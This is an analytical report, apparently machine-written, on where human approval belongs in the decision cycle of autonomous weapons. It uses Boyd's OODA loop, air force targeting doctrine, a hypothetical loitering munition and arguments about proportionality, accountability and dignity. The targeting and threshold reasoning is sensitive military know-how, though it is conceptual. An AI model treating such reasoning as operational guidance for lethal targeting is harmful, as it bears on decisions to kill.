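# Where human involvement belongs in the decision cycle of autonomous weapons, and whether authorising the machine's decision is enough

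## The decision cycle and the places where people enter it

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person carrying out those tasks. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) counts missiles that home on radar emissions, systems that intercept incoming missiles, and even landmines as autonomous weapons under the broad definition that the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross share. Newer machines also do much of the work that comes before an attack. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) describes Ukrainian reconnaissance drones that identify and locate enemy positions on their own, even where satellite navigation fails.

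States have argued for more than a decade, in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, about how much of this work a person must do. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the treaty gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

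One proposal is authorisation, in which a machine proposes each specific attack and the attack goes ahead only if a person approves it. A common argument for authorisation starts from a model of military decisions as a cycle in which a fighter or a force observes, orients, decides and acts. According to this argument, machines do part or all of each stage but are worst at deciding, so a person belongs at that stage. States and scholars dispute what "meaningful human control" requires. Whether authorisation meets that standard depends in part on what the cycle looks like and where in it the person gives approval.

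### Boyd's loop

The cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea. He developed it from the 1970s onwards to explain why some pilots win dogfights, and later extended it to whole armies. Boyd wrote very little prose. He presented his ideas in briefings, and the slides were published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). In his briefing on command and control, he equated the cycle with commanding a force.

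Observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of one's own earlier actions. Orientation is making sense of those observations using experience, knowledge of the setting, purpose and expectation; Boyd's own list includes genetic heritage, cultural tradition and previous experience. Decision is the choice of a course of action. In his last drawing, Boyd wrote "hypothesis" under decision and "test" under action. On this model, a decision to attack is a guess about the world, tested by an attack that nobody can undo.

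Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, points out that Boyd never drew the model as the circle of four arrows most people know, and he thinks that circle a gross simplification. Boyd is partly to blame for the simplification. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on a website about his ideas, he was still describing a linear sequence in 1989 and made his own sketch only in the 1990s, for his final briefing. The sketch, which Air University's *Errata* reprints in full because a printing error had cut it short, has three kinds of arrow. Arrows marked "feed forward" run from observation through orientation and decision to action. Feedback arrows run from decision and action back to observation. Two more, marked "implicit guidance and control", run from orientation straight to observation and to action, as Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*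 describes them.

These last two arrows matter a good deal for anyone placing people in the cycle. The arrow from orientation to observation shows that expectation steers attention: a pilot who thinks an enemy will come out of the sun looks towards the sun. The arrow from orientation to action is the practised response. A pilot who has met the same manoeuvre a hundred times rolls after his opponent without comparing options and choosing one. Boyd approved of this. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they could act together with few explicit orders, which take time and cause friction.

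A check at the "decide" stage therefore governs only actions that pass through that stage. A weapon that fires whenever a sensor reading meets a preset condition goes almost directly from something like orientation to action, as does an operator who presses "approve" out of habit.

Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, the German military term for the focal point of an effort, and the most important part of the loop, because it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". He added that each pass through the loop also changes the orientation a person brings to the next. One of his illustrations, borrowed from the historian Martin van Creveld, is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish had the normal reports, a radio link to his three divisional commanders, a signals staff listening in on the divisions, and air reconnaissance. He still went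 forward to see units for himself and listened in on their radio traffic in person. This gave him sources other than the people reporting to him, which once let him correct an "entirely false" picture of the battle that was forming in a subordinate headquarters.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, observes that Boyd built the OODA loop for one pilot against another, with few inputs, and doubts that it scales to many operators whose loops run at different speeds. He also thinks it leads people to judge decisions by their speed, at the expense of quality and timing. Both criticisms seem right. The loop is still useful as a map of the tasks that someone or something has to perform before and after an attack, and that use does not depend on the claim that the faster side wins.

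### The targeting sequence and the diplomats' three tasks

Air forces divide the cycle more finely, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the globe; "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six steps are now doctrine for dynamic targeting, meaning attacks on targets outside the day's plan, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines each one.

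Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means positively identifying it as worth engaging and locating it precisely enough for an attack. Tracking means watching it continuously, and if the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix or even find it again. In the "target" step, the staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the damage to civilians and their property, and obtain approval. Engaging means confirming once more that the target is hostile, transmitting the order and carrying out the attack. Assessing means finding out what the attack did.

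Approval therefore comes in the fourth of six steps, along with a lot of staff work, and the Air Force warns that this step can be the longest. To save time, staff may do the work of the "target" step in parallel with other steps. If the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, and the crew may get through targeting and engaging without a lengthy approval process. The same doctrine would give the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information or awareness of the situation, which in Boyd's terms is the one that is best oriented.

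Diplomats work with a shorter list: identify, select and engage. According to Lundgren and Wood, the 2026 text of the government experts in Geneva defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can do these three things without intervention by a human operator, with loss of life as the result. The US definition mentions only selecting and engaging. It expressly includes weapons that their operators can override, so a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it counts as autonomous.

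| Boyd's loop | Targeting sequence | Diplomatic tasks | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Find; sensor work in fix and track | Identify, as far as it means detecting | Tracking has no counterpart in the diplomatic list |
| Orient | Fix; the checks on law, rules and civilian damage in "target" | Identify, as far as it means recognising; part of select | Orientation acts on every stage in Boyd's model and has no step of its own in the other two |
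| Decide | Approval in "target"; the order in "engage" | Select | "Select" may mean picking out a candidate or committing to attack it |
| Act | Engage | Engage | The Air Force's "engage" includes a last check that the target is hostile |
| Feedback to observation | Assess | None | The diplomatic list stops at the attack |

The ambiguity of "select" causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose software picks one vehicle out of thirty and a person then agrees to the attack. A government can say that the person selected the target, a critic can reply that the software did, and both readings of the word are defensible.

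### In, on and out of the loop

Officers, engineers and diplomats usually describe a person's place in the decision cycle with one of three phrases. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack without their approval (authorisation). A person is *on the loop* if the weapon attacks unless they stop it (supervision). People are *out of the loop* if the weapon completes the attack and nobody can approve or stop it.

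These labels describe whether a person can permit an attack, veto it, or do neither, but not which stages of the decision cycle the person performs. Three operators could all be in the loop and do quite different work. The first watches live video, spots a launcher under some trees and marks it for the weapon, so she observes, orients and decides. The second receives a still image of a vehicle that software has found and compares it with a recognition chart before he approves the attack. He shares the orienting with the machine and observes almost nothing for himself. The third sees a map symbol and a number and presses a key. In his slides, Boyd listed the "fixed recipe" among the habits that damage a command system, and his description of people left "disconnected from environment, but connected to some formality" fits the third operator rather well.

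"On the loop" is no more informative. Boyd considered replacing control with monitoring in his account of command, but decided that monitoring alone was not enough. He preferred the word "appreciation", which for him included clear perception and a recognition of worth as well as the ability to monitor. A supervisor watching green status lights is monitoring, but whether she appreciates anything about the attack depends on what else she can see. The label "out of the loop" can understate human involvement, because it also covers an officer who studied an area for two days, chose the hour and then launched a missile that nobody can recall.

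Lundgren and Wood reach a similar view by considering definitions. They recommend asking which functions of a weapon are autonomous. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than about one that finds the target and hands the tracking over to a person.

The stage at which people enter the cycle also matters in law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on attackers, whatever weapon they use. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military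 or the harm would be excessive. Distinction depends heavily on orientation. Proportionality requires a judgement at the moment of decision, as well as knowledge of who is near the target and the military value of destroying it. The duty of precaution applies from the start of planning until the attack can no longer be aborted.

### A loitering munition, stage by stage

The rest of this report uses an invented, deliberately simple example: a loitering munition that searches a set area for air-defence vehicles. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until it finds something to strike, then dives into it. When the software in this example finds a likely vehicle, it sends the operator an image, a label and a confidence score, and waits for approval. This message is a nomination, meaning a machine's proposal of a target for human approval.

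Before take-off, planners set the area and hours of the search, choose air-defence vehicles as the class of target, and set the score below which the software sends nothing. They also write the rules of engagement and decide what the munition does if the radio link fails.

During the search, the munition observes by sweeping the ground with its camera. Its software turns the camera towards shapes that resemble the vehicles in its training images, which is a crude version of Boyd's arrow from orientation back to observation. The operator observes the munition's output, so he does not see the tractor it passed over or the launcher it missed unless the design gives him the full video and he has time to watch it.

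Then the software attaches a label, "air-defence vehicle", and a score, say 0.87. The score measures how well the image fits a category the software has learned. It reliably indicates how often the label is right only if someone has tested it against known vehicles in similar conditions. The Air Force's doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification before an attack: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends. The label gives only the type. It may not settle whose vehicle this is, since opposing armies can field the same model, and it does not show whether the crew has abandoned the vehicle or a family is sheltering behind it. Only the operator can supply these parts of orientation during the attack, and he has to rely on the image and whatever else he knows, such as reports from troops nearby, a map of recent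 civilian movement, or what he has seen in an hour of watching the same road.

The decision here has two parts. The munition has already made a selection, in one sense of the word, by nominating this vehicle and not the others. The operator then approves or rejects the nomination. Planners may also have limited his choice, for instance by setting a time after which the nomination lapses, and the vehicle limits it further if it starts to drive away. The munition's loop is nested inside the operator's. Its output is something like a decision, but it enters the operator's loop as an observation, often the main one he has.

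After the operator approves the strike, the munition dives and its software keeps it aimed at the vehicle. If he has a live picture and an abort button, he now supervises the attack he has just authorised, so the same person can be first in the loop and then on the loop during a single strike. If he lacks either, his part is over, and any last check that the target is hostile must be made by software.

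Feedback is the weakest part of this design. The munition destroys its camera along with the vehicle, so unless another drone is filming, nobody in the control post learns whether the target scored at 0.87 was a launcher or a lorry. The operator then reviews the next nomination with no better idea of how far to trust the label. In Boyd's model, each pass through the loop shapes the orientation for the next, so a run of approvals that nobody checks may make the operator more confident even though he is no better informed.

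The wait for approval is the only setting that separates this munition from an autonomous weapon as defined above. If the planners remove it, the same airframe and software identify, select and engage targets without a person. A policy of authorisation relies on that wait being worthwhile. Whether it is depends on which stage of the cycle most needs a person, and on whether a person's approval at the decision stage is enough after a machine has done most of the observing and much of the orienting.

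## The argument that deciding is the hardest stage for machines

The usual case for authorisation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines observe and act well.
2. A decision to kill takes legal and moral judgement, which machines lack.
3. People belong at the stage where machines are weakest.
4. Therefore a person should make each decision to attack.

Premise 1 deals with observing and acting and premise 2 with deciding, but no premise covers orientation, the stage that Boyd considered most important. If machines turn out to be weakest at orientation, premise 3 implies that people should be involved there rather than in deciding.

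### Where the argument comes from

Marra and McNeil (2013), who were law clerks interested in how to regulate drones, come closest to claiming that deciding is the hardest stage. *Understanding "The Loop"* explains the cycle by imagining a man, Dave, and a robot, Hal, who each find a boulder blocking the road. Dave sees that the boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, notices open ground on the left and walks round it. Hal needs sensors to detect the boulder, software to combine the readings into a picture of the road, and a way to choose a route. Marra and McNeil call choosing "perhaps the most difficult stage of the OODA Loop for a machine to execute", because the machine must list the possible moves and then pick the best one, allowing for safety, speed and efficiency.

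This is a hedged remark about getting past a rock. Marra and McNeil add soon after that a machine's strengths depend on its technology, so Hal may be "better at observing than deciding, or better at acting than orienting". Neither sentence is about killing, so citing them as evidence that machines are worst at choosing whom to attack goes beyond what the text supports.

In their proposals for regulation, they borrow a scale from the Air Force Research Laboratory that rates autonomy from 0 to 10 separately for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so one drone could reach 10 at observing and only 5 at deciding. They also use a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At Level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, which is authorisation. At Level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, which is supervision. As one option among several, they suggest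 that regulators could forbid any machine to operate above Level 5 when it shoots, even if it is technically able to.

The American Security Project, a US think tank, classifies whole systems by the human's place in the loop, but its labels do not show whether a human or the machine does the orienting. It counts Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video with machine learning, as "in the loop" because the software passes its findings to human decision-makers. It counts the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as "on the loop" when the gun runs in autonomous mode.

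The argument for putting people at the deciding stage in particular comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Goldfarb, who works on the economics of AI, and Lindsay, who works on military information technology, divide decision-making into data, prediction, judgement and action, and match these to Boyd's four stages. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes recognising a launcher in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will drive. Judgement means determining what is valuable, which they call "the specification of payoffs". Machine learning has made prediction cheap, and they expect this to raise the demand for human judgement, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

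Goldfarb and Lindsay took the idea further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), warning that war may not supply the good data and clear judgement on which commercial AI relies. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, summed up the article with the words "judgment is where humans must intervene". This summary combines premise 3 and the conclusion, although the two scholars' own position is more complicated.

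### What machines do well in 2026

Goldfarb and Lindsay's short history of military automation gives premise 1 some support, because machines have their longest record at the two stages the premise names, acting and observing. Industrial machinery first took over much of acting by moving troops and delivering fire at a distance. Digital networks then took over much of observing by collecting and distributing data. Machine learning is now moving into interpretation.

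The long record of automated recognition does not show that it works well, and recent public evidence is thin. In an April 2026 review, ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, reported that Maven's software identifies objects of interest in drone video significantly faster than human analysts. It called this the clearest available example of automated recognition improving accuracy, but gave no error rates to support that claim. Its footnote for the speed claim leads to a Defense Science Board study from June 2016, a year before the Pentagon launched Maven.

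ARI is more convincing on how recognition fails. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly on pictures of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs, and would still label objects with high confidence. For the loitering munition, this means that a score of 0.87 may be much less reliable on one country's roads than on another's. Marra and McNeil made the underlying point with their robot example. Sensing the boulder is simple for Dave but may be far harder for Hal, and an error in sensing affects every later stage. So premise 1 holds in familiar surroundings but is doubtful in unfamiliar ones, where armies often have to fight.

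Published tests of the other two abilities, interpreting a scene and choosing whether to attack, are much harder to find. ARI cites press reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven during the war in Iran in early 2026, and that automated targeting allowed them to strike at a pace that people alone could not have sustained. It adds that the same operations produced documented targeting errors. These errors can't be used to rank the stages by difficulty unless their causes are known, because a wrong strike could come from a mislabelled building, an out-of-date picture of who uses it, or a bad choice made with the right facts.

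Language models change what premise 2 has to cover. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about systems that classify and forecast. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expressly limited his case to "narrow" AI built for specific tasks. A language model can write a page on whether an attack would be proportionate, which no image classifier could do. The page may be poor, and a fluent one may mislead the officer who reads it. Still, descriptions of older software do not settle whether machines lack judgement, so that claim now needs testing.

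### Whether deciding is hard once orientation is right

Boyd's practised pilot reacts without comparing options, and so does almost nothing at the decision stage. Johnson uses Boyd to criticise plans to automate the cycle, and argues that the machine's weakness is in orientation. He says observations mean little without the experience, culture and knowledge of the setting that a person brings to them. Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, while people can also infer the best explanation of something new to them and change their approach when the situation changes.

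Johnson writes about commanders and strategy, and some of his examples, such as when a state should sue for peace, are very different from decisions about a single munition. His point still applies well enough to those decisions. An operator who knows that the vehicle on his screen is an enemy launcher with its crew aboard and its radar on, and that there are no civilians within half a kilometre, needs about a second to decide to fire. He can refuse just as quickly if he knows that the crew has surrendered. He hesitates when he does not know these things, and most of the difficulty of distinction comes from this kind of uncertainty.

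Goldfarb and Lindsay's own classification of military tasks supports the same conclusion. It sorts tasks by whether data are plentiful or sparse and whether the judgement required is well defined or difficult. Machines have the advantage in logistics, where data are plentiful and the goals clear, while people have it in strategy and command, where data are sparse and the judgements difficult. Their example of sparse data combined with well-defined judgement is targeting error, in which the machine has a clear goal but misreads the scene and fires on civilians or friendly troops. On this account, disasters with autonomous weapons typically start in the orientation stage.

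Some decisions are hard even when all the facts are known. The best example is proportionality, the legal weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

### Which parts of proportionality are estimates

Suppose the munition has found its vehicle beside a farmhouse. Software estimates a 30 per cent chance that a family of four is inside and that, if they are, the blast would have a 50 per cent chance of killing each of them. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If we take the score at face value, the vehicle has a 0.87 chance of being a launcher. Suppose also that a strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying the vehicle. The attack then has a 0.87 × 0.9 ≈ 0.78 chance of destroying a launcher.

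This calculation is useful because it separates two kinds of question. It leaves out injuries and damage to homes, and the law does not require commanders to multiply probabilities.

| Question | Kind | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vehicle a launcher? | Estimate | Inspection of the wreck |
| Is anyone in the farmhouse, and would the blast kill them? | Estimate | A visit, or film from another drone |
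| What would the launcher do if it survived? | Estimate, and a difficult one | Comparison with launchers that did survive |
| How much does stopping that matter to the campaign? | Part estimate, part valuation | Later events, but only in part |
| Are 0.6 expected deaths excessive for a 0.78 chance of removing it? | Valuation | No observation |

The first three rows are prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. A machine with suitable data might do this work better than a tired operator, and an army could measure how much better. The last row is different because two officers could agree on every number and still disagree about whether to attack. Their disagreement would be about how much a launcher is worth compared with a family, which better sensors would not resolve.

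Premise 2 is right that proportionality contains a valuation, which more accurate prediction does not supply. But the valuation need not take place during the attack. The planners could instruct the software never to strike a launcher if the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds 0.2. The munition would then compare 0.6 with 0.2 and hold off. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this possibility. They write that when people can say precisely in advance which conditions call for which action, "one act of human judgment" can apply to a large number of situations. The planners have then already made the moral choice, and deciding may be the easiest stage for the machine.

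The limit may stop fitting the case, though. If headquarters cancels the air raid that the launcher threatened, destroying the launcher gains far less than the planners assumed, and a limit of 0.2 is too generous. The software will apply the old limit unless someone has told it about the cancellation and given it a rule for responding. Goldfarb and Lindsay make a similar point about medicine. Some diagnoses lead to an obvious treatment, which a developer could specify in advance. With diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies so much between patients that it is better to show the machine's prediction to a doctor. They expect war to produce many cases of the second sort. But in such cases the person mainly contributes by recognising that the situation has changed, which Boyd would have called orientation.

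### Values that enter before the decision

Johnson doubts that the line between prediction and judgement will hold in practice, because he expects stress, bureaucratic habit and the pressure to strike first to blur it. He asks how much more human agency there is in a decision based on data that algorithms have mined and interpreted than in one that a machine carries out alone. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people if it selects what they see without disclosing what it has left out.

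I would put the difficulty a little differently from Johnson.

 

The distinction is useful for sorting questions but works badly for sorting stages, because value judgements enter the cycle long before the decision stage. Planners who set the cut-off score, for example, are also judging how bad each kind of mistake is, though they may think they are only adjusting a sensor. Suppose they set it at 0.8 and let the munition attack without further approval. If the score is accurate, a vehicle scoring exactly 0.8 has a four-in-five chance of being a launcher. Attacking it makes sense only if a wrong strike is at most four times as bad as letting a launcher go, since 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. At a cut-off of 0.95, the ratio is 19.

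When an operator authorises the machine's decisions, the cut-off determines which vehicles the operator is told about. A person involved only at the decision stage is therefore constrained by valuations that other people have already made.

Premise 2 also covers moral judgement, which may involve more than weighing harms. Marra and McNeil discuss it using a dilemma from the US Army's *Soldier's Guide*. Two days after a suicide car bomb killed four soldiers at a checkpoint, a large civilian vehicle approaches another checkpoint at high speed. The guide tells soldiers to define the problem, identify the relevant rules and values, and think of possible actions. They then test each action against the rules, its likely effects, the circumstances and a "gut check", which means asking whether it feels right. Marra and McNeil think programmers might be able to code everything except the gut check.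 Even the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believes engineers can build ethics into weapons, placed the gut check "clearly outside the scope of autonomous systems" in 2009.

It is less obvious that the lack of a gut feeling makes the machine's choices worse. A soldier's gut feeling may stop him from carrying out an appalling plan that breaks no rule. But two days after a bombing, that feeling may be fear, and it may lead him to fire on a car carrying a family late for a wedding. Supporting premise 2 would require showing that such feelings improve decisions on balance.

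### Whether people belong where machines are weakest

A planner should look at the gap between person and machine at each stage, and at how much harm errors there cause. Premise 3 compares only the machine's own performance across stages. In an invented example, software labels vehicles correctly 80 times in 100, and people with the full video do so 95 times. Software chooses correctly between attacking and waiting 70 times in 100, and people 72 times. The machine is weakest at choosing, but a person adds fifteen correct answers per 100 at labelling and only two at choosing.

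None of the writers who stress human judgement claims that people are especially good at it. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that judgement is hard, especially when lives are at stake, and that a large literature in political psychology describes the obstacles. Johnson calls human decision-making in war far from perfect and claims only that experience, culture and emotion give people "a sporting chance". These are reasons not to overestimate what a person adds at the decision stage, even if the machine adds less.

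Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If 13 in 100 nominations are mistaken and the images don't reveal the mistakes, an operator with perfect moral judgement will still approve attacks on 13 vehicles that are not launchers. Knowing how to weigh a launcher against a farmhouse does not help him recognise that the supposed launcher is a lorry.

Marra and McNeil suggest a direct remedy. If a first scan suggests that children may be present, because of someone's height, gait or voice, regulations could require the machine to observe for longer or with more kinds of sensor before doing anything else. ARI's main proposal is instead for Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. Five seconds might prevent some reflexive approvals, but the delay will not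 help the operator find out who is in the farmhouse. ARI seems aware of this, since it also wants the Pentagon to require evidence of a system's robustness and known failures before awarding a contract, arguing that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems".

With premise 3 corrected, the argument supports putting people wherever they improve the result most. If a case requires a value judgement that nobody could have made beforehand, that may well be the decision stage. If a label is doubtful or a family has gone unseen, it is the orientation stage, provided that the person there has some source of information besides the machine.

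### The case that machines may follow the law better

All of these premises concern how well machines perform, so the argument weakens as machines improve. Some people expect it to lose all its force. Marra and McNeil quote an official at the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command who said that robots do not get hungry or afraid or forget their orders, and that they will do a better job than humans.

Machines may one day handle distinction and precautions better than the average frightened young soldier, because both consist largely of gathering information and following rules. Soldiers kill unlawfully out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, none of which affect a drone. A drone can wait for a suspicious car to come closer, because no soldier dies if the drone is destroyed. It can apply the same limit on civilian harm in the twentieth hour of an operation as in the first, and it can record what its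 sensors detected.

The strongest reply is that machines carry out unlawful commands as readily as lawful ones. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe the attraction of automated judgement to people at the top: "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." That is a virtue if the commands are lawful. But a soldier ordered to fire on a village may refuse or tell someone, whereas a targeting program will carry on after its owner widens the list of permitted targets. A software fault also recurs in every munition that carries it until somebody notices, while one soldier's misreading affects one checkpoint. And even if a machine follows its limit on civilian deaths more faithfully than any soldier, the limit can still be too high.

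These replies identify real dangers, but none shows that a person must approve each attack. Independent control over target lists would guard against unlawful orders better than approval by an operator who follows the same orders. If trials in realistic conditions showed that a machine killed fewer people unlawfully on its own than with an operator approving the targets it proposed, anyone who had relied on premises 1 to 3 would have to give up the conclusion for that machine in those conditions.

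### Reasons that do not depend on the machine's weakness

Many people would still object, but for a different reason. Marra and McNeil distinguish regulating for accuracy from regulating for accountability. Rules aimed at accuracy might require a high confidence score, long observation and perhaps human approval, all of which become less necessary as machines improve. Rules aimed at accountability are meant to ensure that somebody answers for what happens, however rarely things go wrong.

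The argument from responsibility starts from the fact that nobody can sensibly punish a machine. If it attacks a school bus, the commander may be able to say truthfully that he never chose that target, and the programmer that she never chose any target. If a person has to approve every attack, someone has always made the choice.

The best reply is that a state can decide in advance who will be held responsible. Marra and McNeil point out that a system of accountability could let machines make even decisions to kill, as long as a person takes responsibility for the errors. They have in mind the military commander and perhaps the manufacturer, who would both then have a strong reason to be careful. This would not entirely satisfy people who think blame requires knowledge. If a commander is held responsible for an attack he could not have foreseen, the victims get something, as they do when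 a factory owner pays for an accident, but the commander has not done wrong in the way a murderer has.

That objection has some force, but it applies to the operator too. If he sees only a map symbol and a number and has four seconds to decide, he could not have foreseen the error either, and his approval mostly just makes him easy to identify afterwards. Full responsibility requires a person who understood what the weapon was likely to do and had the power to prevent it. Depending on the weapon, that may be the operator or the officer who chose the area, the hours and the cut-off. The argument shows that there must be such a person, but not at which stage he must act.

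The argument from dignity, which concerns the people under attack, holds that killing someone because a sensor reading crossed a threshold treats a human being as an item to be sorted. Nobody has considered that this person's death needs a justification, or been in a position to show mercy. On this view, greater accuracy does not remove the wrong, because even a correctly identified soldier is owed that consideration. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist whom Marra and McNeil quote, similarly argues that a robot with all the laws of war and a human ability to tell targets apart still "could not be ethical in the same way as is an ethical human".

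Critics can reply that war has always killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner shelling a trench does not know who is in it. If machines made fewer mistakes, we would have to accept more civilian deaths in order to keep a human deciding, and civilians might reasonably object to that. Sharkey's point does little to answer this, since someone who cares mainly about the number of wrongful deaths can agree with him and still prefer the machine.

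A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to shell these people in this trench, and that the long history of impersonal killing does not justify more of it. The disagreement is about whether the manner of a killing matters apart from its results, and testing a weapon cannot resolve it. The argument seems stronger against weapons that select individual people than against a munition that targets launchers, although launchers have crews. In either case, the argument implies that someone must think seriously about the people who will die. An operator who approves a symbol on a map out of habit has not done that, so if the argument succeeds, authorisation alone is not enough.

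## Whether a human can supply the orientation a machine lacks

If machines are weakest at making sense of what their sensors detect, a person who authorises attacks is useful mainly for what he knows that the software does not. How much more he knows depends on where he sits, what he has been watching and how long he has to decide. The operator of the loitering munition starts with an image, a label and a score, and has at most a few minutes before the vehicle drives off.

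### What the operator would have to know

Orientation draws on experience, local knowledge, the commander's purpose and expectations about who else is around. The operator has only some of these.

| Part of orientation | Does the operator have it? | Can he get it in time? | What reaches him only through the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Of vehicles, probably; of this software's mistakes, perhaps not | No | The score |
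| Local knowledge | Only if he has served in the area or studied it | Sometimes, from troops nearby | The position on the map and the part of the scene in the image |
| The commander's purpose | Yes, if someone briefed him | Yes, by radio | Nothing, though the planners' choice of target class reflects an earlier purpose |
| Expectations about civilians | Partly, from briefings and from watching the area | Sometimes, from a second drone or a telephone call | Any people the software has detected, if it looks for people at all |

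An operator may have spent ten years learning to recognise air-defence vehicles, and this helps him read the image. But he would need to have seen the software fail to know when to distrust its label, and he seldom sees this because the munition destroys its own camera when it strikes.

Not every operator has local knowledge. In harvest week, farmers may drive long trailers under tarpaulins at dusk. An operator who grew up in the district would think of that at once, but one who arrived last week at a control post 300 kilometres away would not, and would have no particular reason to ask. If he does ask, somebody near the road has to answer before the nomination lapses. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses raised the general problem of speed at a hearing in Washington that September.

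Purpose is the easiest of these to supply, since a briefing takes minutes and a radio call can correct it. The rest depend on the operator's posting, equipment and luck. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not guarantee that the operator has any of them.

### Situation awareness and how people lose it

Psychologists and engineers study much the same problem under the name of situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who works on how people use automation, defined it in 1988 as having three levels, and sets them out for pilots in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. At Level 1 a person perceives what is present, at Level 2 he understands what it means, and at Level 3 he anticipates what will happen next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) applies the model to an air traffic controller who has to prevent collisions. She perceives the aircraft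 in her airspace, understands that two are on converging courses, and foresees how close they will come if she does nothing. She bases her decision on this, and the pilots' response changes what she perceives next.

Perception (Level 1) corresponds to Boyd's observation, while understanding (Level 2) and anticipation (Level 3) make up most of his orientation. For the munition's operator, Level 1 is seeing the vehicle in the image. Level 2 is knowing that it is an enemy launcher and that its crew is still with it. Level 3 includes knowing that the launcher will be in a village by the time the munition arrives. The software gives the operator a fair amount of information at Level 1, one word at Level 2 and nothing at Level 3.

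In a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, Endsley found that poor situation awareness was a major cause of 88 per cent of those linked to human error. That figure deserves some caution because the concept is so broad that few human errors fall outside it, and because investigators who know how a flight ended can easily see what the crew missed. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, concede that situation awareness is hard to define precisely or measure directly, but consider it useful in engineering models.

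Experiments give better evidence about people who join a process late. Endsley and colleagues automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made it fail. People with less awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do afterwards. How much control they had kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley suggests that automation might reduce awareness because people watch less carefully when they trust the system, get different feedback, and receive information passively instead of seeking it out. The results pointed to passivity as the most likely cause.

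The running example shows why. Someone who has followed a vehicle for twenty minutes, choosing where to point the camera, may have seen it stop at a farm while two men unloaded sacks. She pointed the camera to answer particular questions, and she remembers what she found. The operator who receives a still image of the same vehicle hasn't seen the sacks, and nothing in the image shows him that he has missed anything.

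A navigation task is very different from an attack, and these people knew that the system had failed. An operator who authorises attacks has the harder job of noticing a failure that sets off no alarm. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes how designers have tried to keep people involved by automating only part of a task. Authorisation is a compromise of this kind between manual control and full automation, but it gives the person the last part of the work, after the machine has done most of the seeking and sorting.

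### Deciding inside the machine's picture

The most serious objection to authorisation is that a person who approves a machine's proposal can judge only what the machine presents to him. The software has already determined which vehicle he considers, how much of the surrounding road he sees and which categories are available. If those categories include "air-defence vehicle" and "lorry" but not "abandoned launcher", he will never see a launcher labelled as abandoned, however often abandoned launchers turn up.

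Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a person at the tail end of a process gives only "the nominal appearance" of meaningful control. The software's outputs lack the context people normally use to understand human behaviour, and she lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical weaknesses of such machines. She also warns that people tend to defer to automated outputs, especially under stress. That is a separate problem with its own experimental literature, and even an operator without this tendency would lack the context needed to question the output.

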